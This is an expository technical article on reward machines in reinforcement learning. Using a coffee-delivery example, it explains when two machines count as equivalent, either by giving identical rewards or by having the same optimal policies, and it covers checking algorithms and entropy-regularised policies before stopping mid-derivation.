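# When two reward machines count as equivalent: same rewards or same optimal policies

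## Reward machines and the example used throughout

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes events in an environment as input and outputs rewards. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The machine defines the agent's task. For example, "fetch a coffee, then take it to the office" becomes a diagram of stages, with arrows for events and a number on each arrow for the reward.

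Many different reward machines can describe the same task, and it is not obvious when two of them are equivalent. By one test, two machines are equivalent if they give the same rewards for every sequence of events. By another, they are equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both, even if the rewards differ. The two tests can give different answers, depending on how strongly the agent discounts the future, when a run ends, and what can happen in the environment. People rewrite reward machines to make them smaller or easier to learn from, and language models have begun to write them too, so someone has to decide which test a rewritten machine must pass.

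### Policies, returns and action values

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards don't depend on anything before the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

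Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward loses a factor of γ with each step of delay. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so the first reward counts in full and the tenth has weight γ⁹.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state. There may be several. To find them one works with the action value q\*(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

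q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q\*(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. For γ below 1, a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes only actions whose value is the highest available there. If two actions tie for the top, the policy can split its probability between them in any proportion and stay optimal.

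### The machine

The coffee errand does not fit this model. The agent should be rewarded for entering the office only if it picked up coffee earlier, which can't be determined from its position on the floor plan. A reward that depends on history like this is non-Markovian. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed tracking the relevant history with an automaton they called a reward machine. They noted that reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as a black box that the agent can query but not inspect, even though a programmer wrote it and could give the agent the code. Their running example was a grid of office rooms with coffee, mail and fragile decorations. The machine for the coffee errand had one node each for the start, an agent carrying coffee, a completed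 delivery and a broken decoration.

In its plainest form a reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of nodes, which are the machine's own states (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call them nodes to avoid confusion with the states of the environment);
- a start node u₀;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, ℓ), which gives the next node when the machine reads label ℓ at node u;
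- an output function δᵣ(u, ℓ), which gives the reward for that reading.

A label is a high-level event such as "coffee picked up". A labelling function L(s, a, s′) assigns one label to every transition of the environment. A labelled environment is a Markov decision process that has a labelling function but no rewards of its own. At each step, the agent acts and the environment moves to its next state. The reward machine then reads the label of that transition, moves to its next node and outputs a numerical reward.

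As Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a reward machine is what automata theory calls a Mealy machine (an automaton that produces an output on every transition), with real numbers as outputs. It turns a sequence of labels into an equally long sequence of rewards. In a typical run of the coffee delivery example in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the labels are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

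A reward machine has a finite number of nodes, so its memory is finite. It can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but its rewards cannot depend on an unlimited count of how often something has happened. Alechina and Logan's slides for *Lecture 2* list extensions that add a stack or counters to overcome this limit. The delivery task does not need these extensions.

Definitions of reward machines differ in small ways, some of which matter when comparing machines closely. In the 2018 definition, the reward depended on the pair of nodes that a move connects. In *Reward Machines*, a longer paper published in a journal in 2022, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) made it depend on the node and the label for what they call simple reward machines. Both versions are still used: *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) puts rewards on node pairs, and *Reward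 Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) puts them on nodes and labels. With a fixed set of nodes, the node-pair version is slightly weaker because it cannot give different rewards for two labels that lead from the same node to the same next node.

Differences in when the machine reads labels cause worse confusion. The 2018 paper put labels on states and had the machine read the label of the state just reached; *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also puts them on states. Shehab and colleagues also let the label of the starting state move the machine before the agent acts, so an agent that starts at the coffee counter would start with coffee in hand. Xu and colleagues put labels on transitions, and the first label belongs to the transition caused by the first action. The delivery task follows that convention,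 so the reward for the first label has weight 1, and the reward at step t has weight γ to the power t − 1.

### The product process

Once the agent tracks the machine's node as well as the environment's state, the reward is Markovian again. The resulting product process is a Markov decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node, with the same actions and discount factor as before. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the node that the machine reaches from u on reading L(s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise. The reward for the move is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

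A policy now has the form π(a | s, u), so it chooses an action based on the current environment state s and the machine state u, which summarizes what has happened so far. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any such policy has the same expected return in the product process as in the environment with the machine attached. Everything above about action values and optimal policies therefore applies with pairs (s, u) in place of states, and any standard learning algorithm can run on the product process.

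After each real step, the learner can also look up the reward and next node that the same step would have produced from every other node, and learn from those imagined cases. An agent that enters the office without coffee gets no reward, but it still learns the way there for when it has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this method on four errands in the office grid, with 60 independent trials. It found optimal behaviour far sooner than ordinary Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience) on the product process without the imagined cases.

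### Where reward machines come from

At first people wrote reward machines by hand, and many still do. Alechina and Logan describe how software can turn a temporal logic formula, such as "coffee at some point, and the office at some point after that", into an automaton and then add rewards. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Xu and colleagues infer the machine from rewards that the agent observes during training. Their algorithm keeps a hypothesis machine and, whenever a run contradicts it, replaces it with a smallest machine that fits the evidence.

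The newest source of reward machines is language models. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to turn a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine, which rewards the agent for each sub-goal, such as collecting a key or opening a door. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) have a language model first propose the events worth tracking, then write small machines for parts of the task and combine them into one. A second model, which can read images, decides at each step which events have occurred. Two language models, or one model asked twice, probably won't put the same rewards on the arrows, and a person asked twice wouldn't either.

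### The delivery task

The example is the coffee errand without the mail and the decorations. It uses three labels: c for picking up coffee, o for arriving at the office and n for nothing of interest. The machine has three nodes. It starts at u0, moves to u1 when the agent gets coffee and moves to u2 when the agent then reaches the office. At u2 the errand is over, and the machine loops there forever with reward 0. The 2018 machine also ends in this kind of loop, while the later paper ends the episode at a terminal node.

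Three versions of the machine share these nodes and arrows. Only the payments differ.

| Node | Label | Next node | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | c | u1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| u0 | o or n | u0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 | c or n | u1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| u1 | o | u2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u2 | any | u2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Machine A is the obvious way to specify the errand. It gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. But an agent can wander for a long time before it gets any reward, and Toro Icarte and colleagues identify this sparsity as what makes the task hard to learn. Suppose an engineer therefore rewrites A as B, which gives the agent 0.45 as soon as it has coffee, 0.5 on delivery, and −0.05 for every further step it spends at u1. Potential-based shaping is one systematic way to choose such intermediate rewards. Later a colleague takes the −0.05 in B for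 a leftover and deletes it, which produces C. One would expect roughly the same machine from a language model instructed to reward progress on sub-goals.

In each of the three machines, labels that join the same pair of nodes have the same reward, so all three machines also fit the node-pair definition.

The environments are as small as possible. The agent's first action picks a corridor, and after that it can only walk forward. When it reaches the far end, it stays there, and the label is n from then on.

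| Corridor | Coffee at step | Office at step | Labels up to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | c, then eight n, then o |
| Y | 5 | 11 | four n, c, five n, o |
| Z | 5 | 9 | four n, c, three n, o |

Environment E1 offers a choice between X and Y, and environment E2 offers a choice between X and Z. In X the coffee is at the entrance, so the first move has label c. The first action is the only real decision, so a policy in E1 is determined by one number, the probability of entering X rather than Y. In E2 it is the probability of entering X rather than Z.

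As a product process, E1 has 22 environment states (the entrance, ten positions in X and eleven in Y) and three nodes, which makes 66 pairs. Only 22 of these pairs can occur in a run that starts at the entrance, because the agent's position in a corridor determines whether it has its coffee. An agent in these corridors therefore doesn't need the machine's memory, but it would in an open office where it might reach the same spot with or without coffee. The corridors do make the returns easy to check by hand.

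Toro Icarte and colleagues use γ = 0.9 in their grid experiments, and the example here uses the same value. Under machine A the only reward is the 1 on delivery, so the return is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 in corridor X, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 in Y and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 in Z. These returns are also the action values of the first move. The optimal policy enters X in E1 and Z in E2. In each case it takes the corridor that reaches the office sooner, regardless of where the coffee is along the way.

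An agent with γ = 0.9 maximises discounted reward, so undiscounted totals don't show whether B or C is still the same task as A. Without discounting, A gives 1 in every corridor and C gives 0.95 in every corridor. B gives 0.55 in X, 0.70 in Y and 0.80 in Z, because the charge of 0.05 applies eight times in X, five times in Y and three times in Z. Going by these totals, C looks like A with a small constant subtracted, and B looks like a different task in which the reward depends on the corridor.

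## Output equivalence: the same rewards for every sequence of events

Automata theorists have long compared Mealy machines by their outputs, and they have several algorithms for doing so.

M(λ) denotes the reward sequence that machine M outputs on the label sequence λ. Machines M and N are output-equivalent when M(λ) = N(λ) for every finite λ. The same notion for single nodes is useful in proofs. Xu and colleagues write M[u] for the machine M restarted at node u, and call a node u of M and a node v of N equivalent if M[u](λ) = N[v](λ) for every λ. Two machines are output-equivalent exactly when their start nodes are equivalent, which is how *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines equivalence of Mealy machines. Output equivalence doesn't depend on the number of nodes, the discount factor or the environment.

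The definition assumes that every node has an arrow for every label, as in the delivery machines. People often leave out arrows for events they consider irrelevant. For such partial machines, *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* also defines a weaker relation, which only requires agreement on the input sequences that both machines define. Under this relation, a machine with no arrows would agree with every other machine. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) instead treat a missing arrow as staying at the same node with a reward of 0, which makes the machine complete again.

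### Running two machines side by side

There are infinitely many label sequences, but two finite machines have only finitely many pairs of nodes that they can occupy at the same time. Pous (2014), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests*, gives a simple procedure that explores these pairs. His automata have an output at each state. With outputs on the arrows, as in a reward machine, the procedure goes like this:

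1. Put the pair of start nodes in a queue.
2. Take the next pair (u, v) from the queue. Skip it if it has come up before.
3. For each label, compare the reward that the first machine pays at u with the reward that the second pays at v. If they differ, stop: the machines are not equivalent.
4. If all the rewards agree, add to the queue, for each label, the pair of nodes that the machines move to. Go back to step 2.
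5. If the queue runs empty, the machines are output-equivalent.

*Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) proves that a search of this kind is correct. The search collects exactly the pairs of nodes that some label sequence leads to. If a sequence produced different rewards, the rewards would first differ at some label. The search would have collected the pair of nodes reached just before that label, and step 3 would have found the mismatch.

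Machines with n and m nodes have nm pairs of nodes, and the search processes each pair at most once. With k labels, this takes at most knm comparisons. If the search stores each queued pair with the label sequence that led to it, a failed check also returns a shortest counterexample, because the search processes pairs closer to the starting pair first.

A shortest counterexample has at most n + m − 1 labels, which can be far fewer than the number of pairs. This bound follows from grouping the n + m nodes of both machines by the rewards they give for single labels, then for sequences of two labels, then three, and so on. Each round can only split groups, and once a round splits none, no later round will. There can be at most n + m groups, so any two nodes that differ must do so within n + m − 1 labels. Counterexamples can be about this long. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA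 Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) describes automata with n states in which the shortest sequence that separates some pair of states has length n − 2.

For machines A and B of the delivery task, the check ends at the first pair, (u0, u0). A gives a reward of 0 for the label c (coffee) and B gives 0.45, so a single c is a counterexample. The same label is a counterexample for A and C. B and C give the same rewards for all three labels at the start, but once both are at u1, B gives a reward of −0.05 for c or n and C gives 0. Their shortest counterexamples are therefore two labels long, for example c, n.

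Now take a copy of A in which the node u1 appears twice, as u1a and u1b. Coffee leads from u0 to u1a, and every further c or n switches between the two. Reaching the office from either one leads to u2 and pays 1. The copy remembers whether the number of steps since the coffee is odd or even, and makes no use of it. The check visits these pairs:

| Pair (A, copy) | Label c | Label o | Label n |
|---|---|---|---|
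| (u0, u0) | both pay 0, go to (u1, u1a) | both pay 0, stay | both pay 0, stay |
| (u1, u1a) | both pay 0, go to (u1, u1b) | both pay 1, go to (u2, u2) | both pay 0, go to (u1, u1b) |
| (u1, u1b) | both pay 0, go to (u1, u1a) | both pay 1, go to (u2, u2) | both pay 0, go to (u1, u1a) |
| (u2, u2) | both pay 0, stay | both pay 0, stay | both pay 0, stay |

After four of the twelve possible pairs the queue is empty, so A and its copy are output-equivalent.

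### Faster methods

The pair search does some unnecessary work. Once it has matched u1 with both u1a and u1b, it has in effect matched u1a with u1b, but it doesn't use this. An algorithm that Hopcroft and Karp published in 1971 uses such implied matches by keeping groups of nodes that must be equivalent if the machines are. It merges two groups whenever it matches a node from one with a node from the other, and skips any pair whose nodes already share a group. Each merge leaves one group fewer, so there are at most n + m − 1 merges. A union-find data structure makes each merge and look-up take almost constant time. According to Almeida and colleagues, the total time is proportional to k(n + m), apart from a factor that stays at 4 or below for any practical size. The original algorithm looked for mismatches only at the end, and Almeida and colleagues added a check that stops it at the first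 one.

Partition refinement tests whether two machines are equivalent by sorting the nodes of both into groups. Two nodes start in the same group if, for each label, they give the same reward as each other. The method then splits a group whenever some label takes its members to different groups. When no more groups split, the machines are equivalent if their start nodes are in the same group.

| Method | Running time for k labels, n and m nodes |
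|---|---|
| Pair search | knm |
| Partition refinement, Moore | k(n + m)² |
| Partition refinement, Hopcroft | k(n + m) log(n + m) |
| Union-find, Hopcroft and Karp | nearly k(n + m) |

The two running times for partition refinement come from *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010). Hopcroft's algorithm is about as fast as partition refinement can be, because *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) reports that every algorithm of this kind needs at least on the order of N log N steps on some automata with N states. Union-find is therefore the better choice for a yes-or-no answer, but partition refinement also produces the smallest equivalent machine, with one node per group. Applied to the copy of A, it merges u1a and u1b and returns A. The fast versions don't guarantee shortest counterexamples, but *Computing minimal distinguishing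 Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (2023) gets minimal counterexamples from a slower version that always splits by the oldest groups first.

Most reward machines have so few nodes that any of these methods would do. The number of labels is more likely to cause trouble.

### When a label is a set of propositions

The delivery task has three labels, but in the usual definition of a reward machine, a label is the set of all propositions that are true at a step, so "coffee" and "mail" can occur together. Ten propositions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels, and twenty give more than a million. Every node needs an arrow for each label, and step 3 of the check has to go through all of them.

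In practice, people write a formula, called a guard, on each arrow to stand for all the labels that satisfy it. Automata with guards are called symbolic automata. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) motivates them with the example of UTF-16 text, for which an ordinary automaton needs 2¹⁶ arrows out of every state. Guards can also handle infinite alphabets, such as the natural numbers.

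With guards, step 3 loops over pairs of guards instead of labels. At a pair of nodes (u, v), it takes each guard on an arrow out of u with each guard on an arrow out of v and checks whether any label satisfies both. If so, it compares the two rewards and queues the two next nodes. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) uses a similar product of two symbolic automata to test whether they are equivalent. In the delivery task, u0 needs only the guards "coffee" and "not coffee", so comparing A and B at (u0, u0) involves four pairs of guards, even with twenty propositions. Two of those pairs are contradictory, and the pair in which both guards are "coffee" already shows the mismatch.

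Another method first groups the labels that no guard can tell apart, then runs the ordinary check with one label from each group. *Reasoning about Regular Properties* (2023) notes that this works for large alphabets but not when the number of groups becomes too large. Pous stores the arrows as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that test one proposition at a time, and walks through two diagrams together so that each pair of next states enters the queue once. In his example, eight labels lead to only three different pairs, so his method queues three pairs where the plain procedure queues eight. None of these methods removes the worst case, because deciding whether two arbitrary guards can hold together is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm.

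### Only the sequences that can happen

Output equivalence requires two machines to give the same rewards for every label sequence, even those that no run of the environment could produce, which is often stricter than necessary. Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if some run from the initial state produces it and each step of that run has positive probability. Two machines are attainably output-equivalent in an environment if they give the same rewards for every attainable sequence.

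For example, suppose a copy of A also gives a reward of 1 for the label o at u0, when the agent reaches the office without coffee. The copy isn't output-equivalent to A, because the two machines give different rewards for the one-label sequence o. But in the corridors X, Y and Z the agent always passes the coffee before it reaches the office, so the two machines always give the same rewards in E1 and E2. They would no longer be equivalent in an open office where the agent can walk straight to the desk, because the copy would reward it for arriving without coffee. The relaxation doesn't make B or C equivalent to A, since every corridor contains a coffee and both machines give 0.45 for it.

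To decide attainable output equivalence, the pair search explores the joint product, whose states are triples of an environment state and a node from each machine, and follows only moves with positive probability. There are at most |S|nm triples, where |S| is the number of environment states. A shortest path to a mismatch never repeats a triple, so a shortest counterexample has at most |S|nm labels. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also shortens joint paths through two machines by removing cycles. Xu and colleagues prove a much larger bound, 2^|S| · (n + m + 2) − 1, because they first convert the environment into a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger. For E1 and two machines with three nodes each, their bound is 33,554,431 labels, while the joint product gives a bound of 198.

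A program that learns a reward machine from its own experience can't be expected to achieve more than attainable equivalence, because it never sees unattainable sequences. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had an agent learn to drive through a residential area under right-of-way rules. The machine it inferred differed from the true one, but both gave the same rewards for every attainable sequence.

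Corazza and colleagues use the same relaxation to divide a task between agents. In their example, one agent has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and another then goes through the door and powers a generator. The team's reward machine gives no reward if the generator comes on before the pipe is closed. Each agent gets a smaller machine that reads only the events that agent can sense. Together, the small machines are not equivalent to the team's machine, because on the sequence door, generator, pipe, both small machines give a reward of 1 and the team's machine gives 0. But this sequence can't occur, because a one-way ramp prevents the first agent from going back to the pipe after unlocking the door. The researchers express that fact as a small automaton, and when they run it alongside both sides of the comparison, the check succeeds. The automaton may allow some sequences that the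 environment doesn't, so the method doesn't require a full model of the environment. The researchers also prove that machines that pass the strict check always pass the relaxed one.

### Equal outputs give equal optimal policies

Output-equivalent machines make the same behaviour optimal. Xu and colleagues prove this by showing that equivalent nodes have equal optimal action values. They consider an agent with only k steps left and let k grow.

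Let qₖ(s, u, a) be the highest expected return over k steps for an agent that starts at environment state s and node u and takes action a first. With no steps left, q₀ = 0. Otherwise, as in the Bellman equation,

qₖ(s, u, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ · max qₖ₋₁(s′, u′, a′) ],

where ℓ = L(s, a, s′) is the label of the move and u′ = δᵤ(u, ℓ) is the node it leads to.

Suppose node u of one machine is equivalent to node v of the other. Then u and v give the same reward for any next label ℓ, because the definition of equivalence includes sequences of length one. The nodes that ℓ leads to, u′ from u and v′ from v, are also equivalent. If u′ and v′ gave different rewards for some sequence λ, then u and v would give different rewards for ℓ followed by λ, which contradicts their equivalence.

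The rest follows by induction on k. For k = 0, all values are zero. Assume that equivalent nodes have equal values for k − 1 steps. In the formulas for qₖ at u and at v, the probabilities are the same because the environment is the same, and the rewards are the same because the nodes are equivalent. The maxima are the same by assumption, because u′ and v′ are equivalent. So the values for k steps are equal too.

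As k grows, qₖ approaches the optimal action value q\*, because rewards after step k can change the return by at most γᵏR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward. This bound shrinks to zero when γ < 1, so q\*(s, u, a) = q\*(s, v, a) for every state and action. The same actions are therefore best at u and at v, and the machines have the same optimal policies, given a way to compare policies defined over different sets of nodes.

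Xu and colleagues use this result to save training time. When their algorithm replaces its current machine with a new one, it looks for equivalent nodes and copies the learned action values across.

Output equivalence preserves more than the optimal policies. Any run earns the same rewards under both machines, so every policy has the same expected return under both. The same is true of attainable output equivalence for runs from the initial state. At combinations of state and node that no such run reaches, the optimal actions may differ.

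### Random rewards

In some tasks, the reward varies by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that digs up ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. In the paper's stochastic reward machines, each arrow has a probability distribution, and the agent receives a reward drawn at random from it.

Two machines are equivalent in expectation if, for every label sequence, the rewards at each position have the same expected value. Requiring identical distributions would be too strict here. For example, a version of A that gives a reward of either 0 or 2 on delivery, with equal probability, is equivalent in expectation to A because the mean reward is still 1.

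Machines that are equivalent in expectation have the same optimal policies. Corazza and colleagues prove this by replacing every distribution with its mean, which doesn't change any action value because only the expected reward enters the Bellman equation. The two machines then become ordinary reward machines with identical outputs, so the earlier result applies. The side-by-side check also works if it compares means. The result assumes that the agent maximises expected return. An agent that disliked risk might prefer a certain 1 to an even gamble between 0 and 2.

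The result makes learning easier, because a learner only has to get the mean rewards right. Corazza and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, and it learned to act optimally on both the mining task and a farming task, with ten runs each. The earlier algorithm by Xu and colleagues, which is designed for exact rewards, timed out on both tasks. On the mining task, it kept inferring ever larger machines to account for the noise.

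When Corazza and colleagues introduce their definition, they describe exact equality of outputs as necessary for ordinary reward machines. Equal outputs are sufficient for two machines to have the same optimal policies, but not necessary. Doubling every reward in A doubles every return, so the same policies remain optimal in every environment, but the new machine fails the check on the sequence c, o. Machine B, a less obvious example, differs from A at the first coffee but has the same optimal policies for γ = 0.9, because its extra rewards are an instance of potential-based shaping.

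## What it means for two machines to have the same optimal policies

A policy for a reward machine has the form π(a | s, u), where u is one of that machine's nodes. Another machine has other nodes, so a policy written for one can't be applied directly to the other. This is true even of machine A and its copy with the doubled node, which give the same rewards for every label sequence. A policy for A specifies how to act at u1, while a policy for the copy specifies this separately for u1a and u1b. Comparing optimal policies therefore first requires a way to write a policy that fits both machines.

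### The joint product

One way to compare the optimal policies of two machines, M and N, is to run both at once in the joint product, whose states are triples (s, u, v) of an environment state s, a node u of M and a node v of N. Each machine gives a reward function on these triples. Both reward functions are then defined on the same process, so a policy π(a | s, u, v) can be evaluated under either.

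Adding N doesn't change which actions are best under M, because v affects neither M's rewards nor the environment. The optimal action value under M is still q\*(s, u, a), and under N it is still q\*(s, v, a). So M and N are optimal-policy equivalent when

the best actions under M at (s, u) = the best actions under N at (s, v)

for every triple (s, u, v) that some run from the start can reach. Both sides are sets, since several actions can tie for the highest value. The values depend on the environment and on γ, so the equivalence only holds for a stated environment and a stated γ.

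Ties are a good reason to use the joint product. Suppose an agent with coffee comes to a fork where two equally long passages lead to the office, and it can reach the fork after an odd or an even number of steps. Under the copy of A, "left at u1a, right at u1b" is an optimal policy. No policy for A alone can do this, because A doesn't track whether the number of steps is odd or even. The copy's own optimal policies can therefore produce more behaviours than A's, so a test that compared those behaviours would count the two machines as different even though their outputs are identical. In the joint product, a policy can depend on whether the copy is in u1a or u1b no matter which machine supplies the rewards, so both machines have the same optimal policies.

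### Policies that depend on history

Shehab and colleagues remove the nodes from the policy altogether. Their prefix tree policy maps an environment state s and the sequence of labels so far, σ, to probabilities over actions:

π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the node that the machine reaches from its start node on reading σ.

A prefix tree policy covers every label sequence that the environment can produce and every state in which that sequence can end. The sequences form a tree that branches with each new label, hence the name. After the labels c, n, a policy for A uses its instruction for u1, and a policy for the copy uses its instruction for u1b. If the two instructions agree, the prefix tree policies also agree at that point.

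Two reward machines are policy-equivalent with respect to a labelled environment if their optimal policies induce the same prefix tree policy. The definition comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally. In this version of the problem, the observer sees states, actions and labels, but neither the rewards nor the machine's nodes. The prefix tree policy contains everything such an observer could learn about the agent's choices, so the observer cannot distinguish two machines that induce the same one.

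Output-equivalent machines are always policy-equivalent, as Shehab and colleagues point out. For machines with a single node, the definition of policy equivalence reduces to the usual one for ordinary reward functions. They call a machine minimal if it has the fewest nodes of all machines policy-equivalent to it in the given environment. A minimal machine can be much smaller than the smallest output-equivalent machine. In E1, for example, the agent always gets coffee before it reaches the office, and it reaches the office only once. A one-node machine that gives 1 for the label o and 0 for anything else is therefore policy-equivalent to A in E1, although A has three nodes and no machine output-equivalent to A has fewer.

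Comparing two known machines doesn't require the whole infinite tree. If their prefix tree policies differ after some long history, cutting out that history's loops in the joint product leaves a shorter history that ends at the same triple, so the policies differ there too. It is therefore enough to check histories of up to |S|nm labels, which is also the limit on the length of a shortest counterexample to attainable output equivalence.

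*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by the same three researchers, assumes that the observer doesn't know the labels either. The policy then depends on the sequence of environment states so far, and is called a history policy. The paper compares labelled reward machines, each of which is a machine together with its own labelling function. Two of them are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies induce the same history policy, even if they read entirely different labels. For example, renaming c, o and n to 1, 2 and 3, both in the labelling function and on the arrows of A, produces a machine with the same history policy as A. Output equivalence can't compare these two machines, because they have no input sequences in common.

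### All optimal policies or only some

"The same optimal policies" can mean that the two machines' sets of optimal policies are equal, that one contains the other, or that they overlap.

Sharing an optimal policy is too weak a test of equivalence. A machine that always gives 0 makes every policy optimal, so it shares an optimal policy with every other machine. The relation also isn't transitive. Machine A and a machine −A that gives −1 for a delivery each share an optimal policy with the all-zero machine, but they share none with each other in E1. There, the optimal policy under A enters X, and the one under −A enters Y to put off the penalty for as long as possible.

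If every policy that is optimal under a rewritten machine is also optimal under the original, then any optimal policy that training finds does the original task as well as possible. The reverse inclusion, where every policy that is optimal under the original is also optimal under the rewritten machine, doesn't guarantee this. The all-zero machine satisfies it for every original, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so training on that machine could produce any policy.

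For an example of the useful direction, give the agent a choice between corridor X and a new corridor W, which has coffee at step 5 and the office at step 10. Under A with γ = 0.9, both corridors return 0.387, so every policy is optimal. Under C the returns are

X: 0.45 + 0.5 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.644
W: 0.45 · 0.9⁴ + 0.5 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.489

and only entering X is optimal. An agent trained on C would also be optimal under A in this environment, so for someone who only wants deliveries the rewrite does no harm. But A leaves the choice of corridor open and C doesn't. Optimal-policy equivalence requires equal sets, so A and C fail it here.

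*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) offers a general way to think about what counts as equivalent. Two reward functions are equivalent if some chosen object computed from each, such as its set of optimal policies, is the same for both. Any relation defined this way is symmetric and transitive, which rules out requiring only that one set of optimal policies contain the other or that the two sets overlap. If a second object can be computed from the first, the second gives an equivalence at least as loose as the first. In this framework, a reward function learned from data is good enough for a purpose if the object needed for that purpose is the same as under the true reward function.

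### States that optimal play never visits

In that paper, Skalse and colleagues call a policy optimal if it maximises the expected return from the starting distribution. Such a policy can take any action in states it never reaches. The stricter definition used for the delivery task requires the highest expected return from every state.

The two definitions can disagree about whether machines are equivalent. Add a fork to E1, one step into corridor Y. One branch is Y as before, with coffee at step 5 and the office at step 11. The other branch, V, has coffee at step 3 and the office at step 13. The returns, counted from the entrance with γ = 0.9, are:

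| Route | Under A | Under C |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.387 | 0.644 |
| Y | 0.349 | 0.470 |
| V | 0.282 | 0.506 |

Under both machines, X is the best choice at the entrance, and an agent that enters X never reaches the fork. If policies are judged by their return from the entrance, A and C have the same optimal policies, which are all those that enter X, whatever they would do at the fork. At the fork, however, the best choice is Y under A and V under C. If the agent's first step occasionally slipped and sent it into the wrong corridor, it would behave differently under the two machines.

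The prefix tree policy covers every state and history that the environment allows, including those that optimal play never reaches. The condition on the joint product also covers all of them, so A and C are not equivalent in this environment by either standard.

### Entropy-regularised policies

Shehab and colleagues don't use the ordinary optimum. Their agent maximises

Σ γᵗ · [ reward at step t + λ · H(π at step t) ]

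in expectation, where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ > 0 sets how much the agent gains from spreading its choices. The optimal policy for this objective, which Skalse and colleagues call the maximal causal entropy policy, is

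π(a | s, u) = exp(Q(s, u, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, u, a′)/λ).

Here Q is a "soft" action value. It satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum over next actions replaced by λ log Σ exp(Q(s′, u′, a′)/λ), a smoothed maximum that approaches the ordinary maximum as λ goes to zero.

This choice removes the previous two ambiguities. There is exactly one optimal policy, so there are no sets of policies to compare. That policy gives every action positive probability everywhere, so it can reach every state and history that the environment allows. With enough recorded runs, an observer can therefore estimate the whole policy to any fixed depth.

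On the other hand, the size of the rewards now matters. In E1 the agent has only one real decision, so the soft action values at the entrance are just the returns, 0.387 for X and 0.349 for Y. Here is the probability of entering X under A, and under a version of A with every reward doubled:

| λ | Under A | Under A with doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 99.96% |

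Under the ordinary optimum, both machines send the agent into X every time and are equivalent in every environment. Under the regularised optimum, they are not equivalent for any λ. Doubling both the rewards and λ only doubles the objective, so the policy stays the same. Doubling the rewards alone therefore has the same effect as halving λ, which makes the agent choose the higher-reward option more often.

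Equality of regularised policies is a stricter requirement than equality of ordinary optimal policies. To see this, write V for the smoothed maximum of Q at a state. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives

λ log π(a | s, u) = Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u).

If M and N induce the same policy, then Q − V must be the same for both at every reachable triple of the joint product and for every action. Writing out Q by its Bellman equation and rearranging gives

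N's expected reward = M's expected reward + γ · (expected Φ at the next triple) − (Φ at the current triple),

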